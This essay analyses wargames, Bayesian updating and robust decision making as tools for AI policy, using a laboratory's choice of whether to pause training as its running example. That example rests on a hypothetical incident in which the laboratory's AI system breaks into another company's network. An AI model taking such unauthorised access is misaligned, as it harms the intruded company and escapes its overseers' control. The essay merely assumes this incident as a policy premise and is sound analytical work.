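But ten games by one design team share a scenario, a set of rules and probably an umpire. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the team's design makes every game escalate, whatever would happen in reality. If the design doesn't have this fault, each game escalates with probability 1/2 if the real crisis would, and 1/6 if it wouldn't. For a single game, these assumptions give the same 0.7 and 0.5 as before. For ten escalations in a row, they give

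P(ten escalations | real crisis would escalate) = 0.4 + 0.6 × (1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.4006

P(ten escalations | real crisis wouldn't) = 0.4 + 0.6 × (1/6)¹⁰ ≈ 0.4000

The two numbers are almost the same, so the official should go back to her original 20%. Ten escalations in ten games are strong evidence that the design is faulty, but almost no evidence about the real crisis. Five escalations in ten games would be far more alarming, because a design that always causes escalation can't produce five peaceful games. She could then rule out that fault, and her estimate should rise to about 83%.

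RAND's two Cold War Games show how much a game can depend on the team that builds it. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, each game reflected its division's approach to including politics and psychology in the study of war. Someone who saw only the mathematicians' games or only the social scientists' would have seen a consistent pattern and might have trusted it. Hanley recommends having different teams model the same situation. If two teams' results differ substantially, neither model is an objective picture of the situation.

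If ten separate teams each ran one game and the flaws in their games were unrelated, ten escalations would justify the 88% figure. But real teams read the same papers and often recruit the same players, so the right figure would be lower.

### Should a laboratory pause if its rivals may not?

A company that knows these limits can still test a decision. Suppose a system belonging to the leading AI laboratory has broken into another company's network. The laboratory can continue training with extra monitoring or pause for three months. If it pauses, its two main rivals may or may not do the same.

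RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) introduces the race with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two captured partners each do better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if both stayed silent. A laboratory in that position would never pause, because it would do better to carry on whatever its rivals did. But a pause might be worthwhile if rivals joined it, since the laboratory could then fix the fault without falling behind. Suppose a pause is worth 3 points to the laboratory if its rivals follow and costs it 1 point if they don't. If q is the probability that they follow, pausing is better when

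3q − (1 − q) > 0, so q > 0.25

The laboratory doesn't need an exact value of q, only good reason to believe that it is above or below 25%.

**Past analogues.** The staff start with earlier pauses and record who followed, for how long, and how anyone could tell. In 1974, leading biologists called for a halt to some experiments with recombinant DNA, and other researchers largely complied until scientists agreed on safety rules at a conference the next year. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958, but France, which hadn't joined them, tested its first bomb in 1960, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961. These cases suggest that q depends on how much an outsider can gain by carrying on. The staff can't use them to put a number on q, partly because people remember the pauses that others joined and forget those that nobody noticed.

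Niblack and Kanter designed their crisis game so that researchers could change one variable and run it again. The variable here is whether the rivals publicly promised, before the incident, to join any pause. Each version needs different players, so that nobody brings lessons from one into the other. Rival teams should meet in separate rooms, and the game should cover a year or two after the pause, so that no team gains by taking a lead on the last turn.

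In half of the games, the organisers should order the laboratory's team to pause. If teams always chose freely, they would mostly pause when their rivals already seemed willing to follow, and the games would overstate how often rivals follow. With about 40 games in each version, the staff could detect a large effect. With five or six, they could still find flaws, such as a promise so vague that both rivals think they have kept it.

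**Forecasts on early signs.** Nobody can check a forecast of what would have happened without the pause, but forecasters can also predict events that will be known within weeks, such as whether a rival will let outside evaluators inspect its systems within two weeks of the laboratory's announcement. Suppose the probability of this sign is 0.8 if the rival will follow the pause and 0.2 if it won't. If q, the probability that the rival will follow, starts at 20%, it rises to 50% when the sign appears and falls to 6% when it doesn't. The sign can therefore change the decision, so the laboratory can begin with a two-week pause and extend it only if the sign appears.

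Forecasters may give a high probability to "If the laboratory pauses, will its rivals pause?" because they assume that it would pause only after a terrible incident, which would frighten its rivals anyway. They should therefore read a fixed description of the incident before estimating whether the rivals would pause if the laboratory did and if it did not, so that only the laboratory's decision differs between the two questions.

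At least three independent organisations should each design their own games, recruit their own players and submit their results before seeing anyone else's. One of them should be an organisation that expects a pause to fail. The laboratory's executives shouldn't write any of the scenarios or act as umpires.

Before the first game, the laboratory writes down what it will do after each possible result and gives a copy to someone outside the company.

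| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| Rivals follow in most games in every team's design, even without a promise | Pause for three months |
| Rivals follow only if they had promised to | Pause for two weeks, seek a promise, then decide |
| Rivals rarely follow, even after promising | Pause only if it would be worth doing alone |
| The teams' results conflict | Disregard the games' results about rivals and rely on the early signs |

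The executives shouldn't run the test if they would make the same decision after every result. If some results would change their decision, the written list makes it harder for them to explain away a result they dislike.

### Choosing a policy without a forecast

Defenders of these methods can point out that the laboratory has to decide anyway. If its executives don't run games or work through counterfactuals, they will rely on unaided judgement. In Green's experiments, people's unaided predictions were hardly better than chance. The executives have no more precedents to learn from than a wargamer does, and events that nobody can foresee will surprise them too. Their assumptions are also harder to criticise, because nobody has written them down.

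The defence also doesn't depend on knowing probabilities. Robust decision making, a method that RAND researchers helped to develop, is for cases where people don't know the probabilities or can't agree on them. Analysts use a computer model to test a proposed policy in many possible futures and look for the conditions under which it fails. They then revise the policy and test it again. They aim for a policy that does acceptably well in nearly all of these futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

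In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) recommends methods of this kind for a rapidly changing world, using several models and involving the people affected. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes generating thousands of scenarios for AI and designing policies that can adapt as events unfold. Girven similarly hopes that RAND's games will help governments design measures that "hold up under uncertainty".

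The laboratory's decision can serve as a small example. The table scores each policy from 0 to 10 in four invented scenarios.

| Scenario | Continue | Pause for three months | Pause for two weeks, extend if rivals follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious fault, rivals follow | 1 | 10 | 8 |
| Serious fault, rivals carry on | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Minor fault, rivals follow | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| Minor fault, rivals carry on | 10 | 3 | 8 |
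| Largest gap below the best policy | 9 | 7 | 2 |

If serious and minor faults are equally likely, these scores give the gain of 3 points and the loss of 1 point used earlier. The short pause is never the best policy, but it is never more than two points behind the best. Executives could all accept it even if they disagree about how serious the fault is or what their rivals will do.

This is a good argument for the short pause, but it depends on which scenarios are in the table. Suppose we add a fifth in which even a two-week delay lets a reckless rival take a permanent lead. There, continuing scores 10 and both pauses score 0. The largest gap is now 10 points for either pause and 9 for continuing, so continuing becomes the most robust policy by this measure. Whether to include the fifth scenario depends on how likely it is, which is the kind of judgement the method was supposed to avoid.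 Generating thousands of scenarios doesn't solve the problem if they all come from one model, just as ten games by one team may all share the same fault.

### When a game feels like proof

The comparison with unaided judgement also leaves out the harm a game can do. An executive who relies on her own judgement usually knows she is guessing, but after two days of playing out a crisis she may think she has seen what would happen. Peter Perla, in the same report as Hanley, argues that a game affects people's beliefs more when they have little or no real experience of the situation, and warns of the danger in the phrase "We proved that in the wargame." Nobody has experienced a crisis over superhuman AI, so the danger should be greatest in games about one. Levine gave a similar warning at RAND in 1964, and Tetlock and Lebow found that imagining outcomes in detail can make them seem more likely.

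In the earlier example, one escalating game justified raising the official's estimate from 20% to 26%. If the game is so vivid that she comes out believing 60%, her estimate is 34 points too high. Without the game it would have been only six points too low, so she would have been better off not playing.

Some wargames are designed to be vivid. Panda and Reddie, writing in War on the Rocks, distinguish wargames that educate or train people from those that try to answer a question. An organiser who wants to teach officials about AI risk has good reason to make the crisis memorable, but those officials may later cite the game as evidence. Other organisers may want to win an argument. Brewer cites the games that Japan's Total War Research Institute ran before Pearl Harbor to show how games can be used to support what an institution or a person already wants.

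Unaided judgement is therefore the right comparison only if players change their estimates by roughly as much as a game justifies. Organisers can easily check this by asking each player for a probability before and after the game. If the average rises from 20% to 60% after a single game, they should ask the players what else they learned that would justify the other 34 points, and report the answers.
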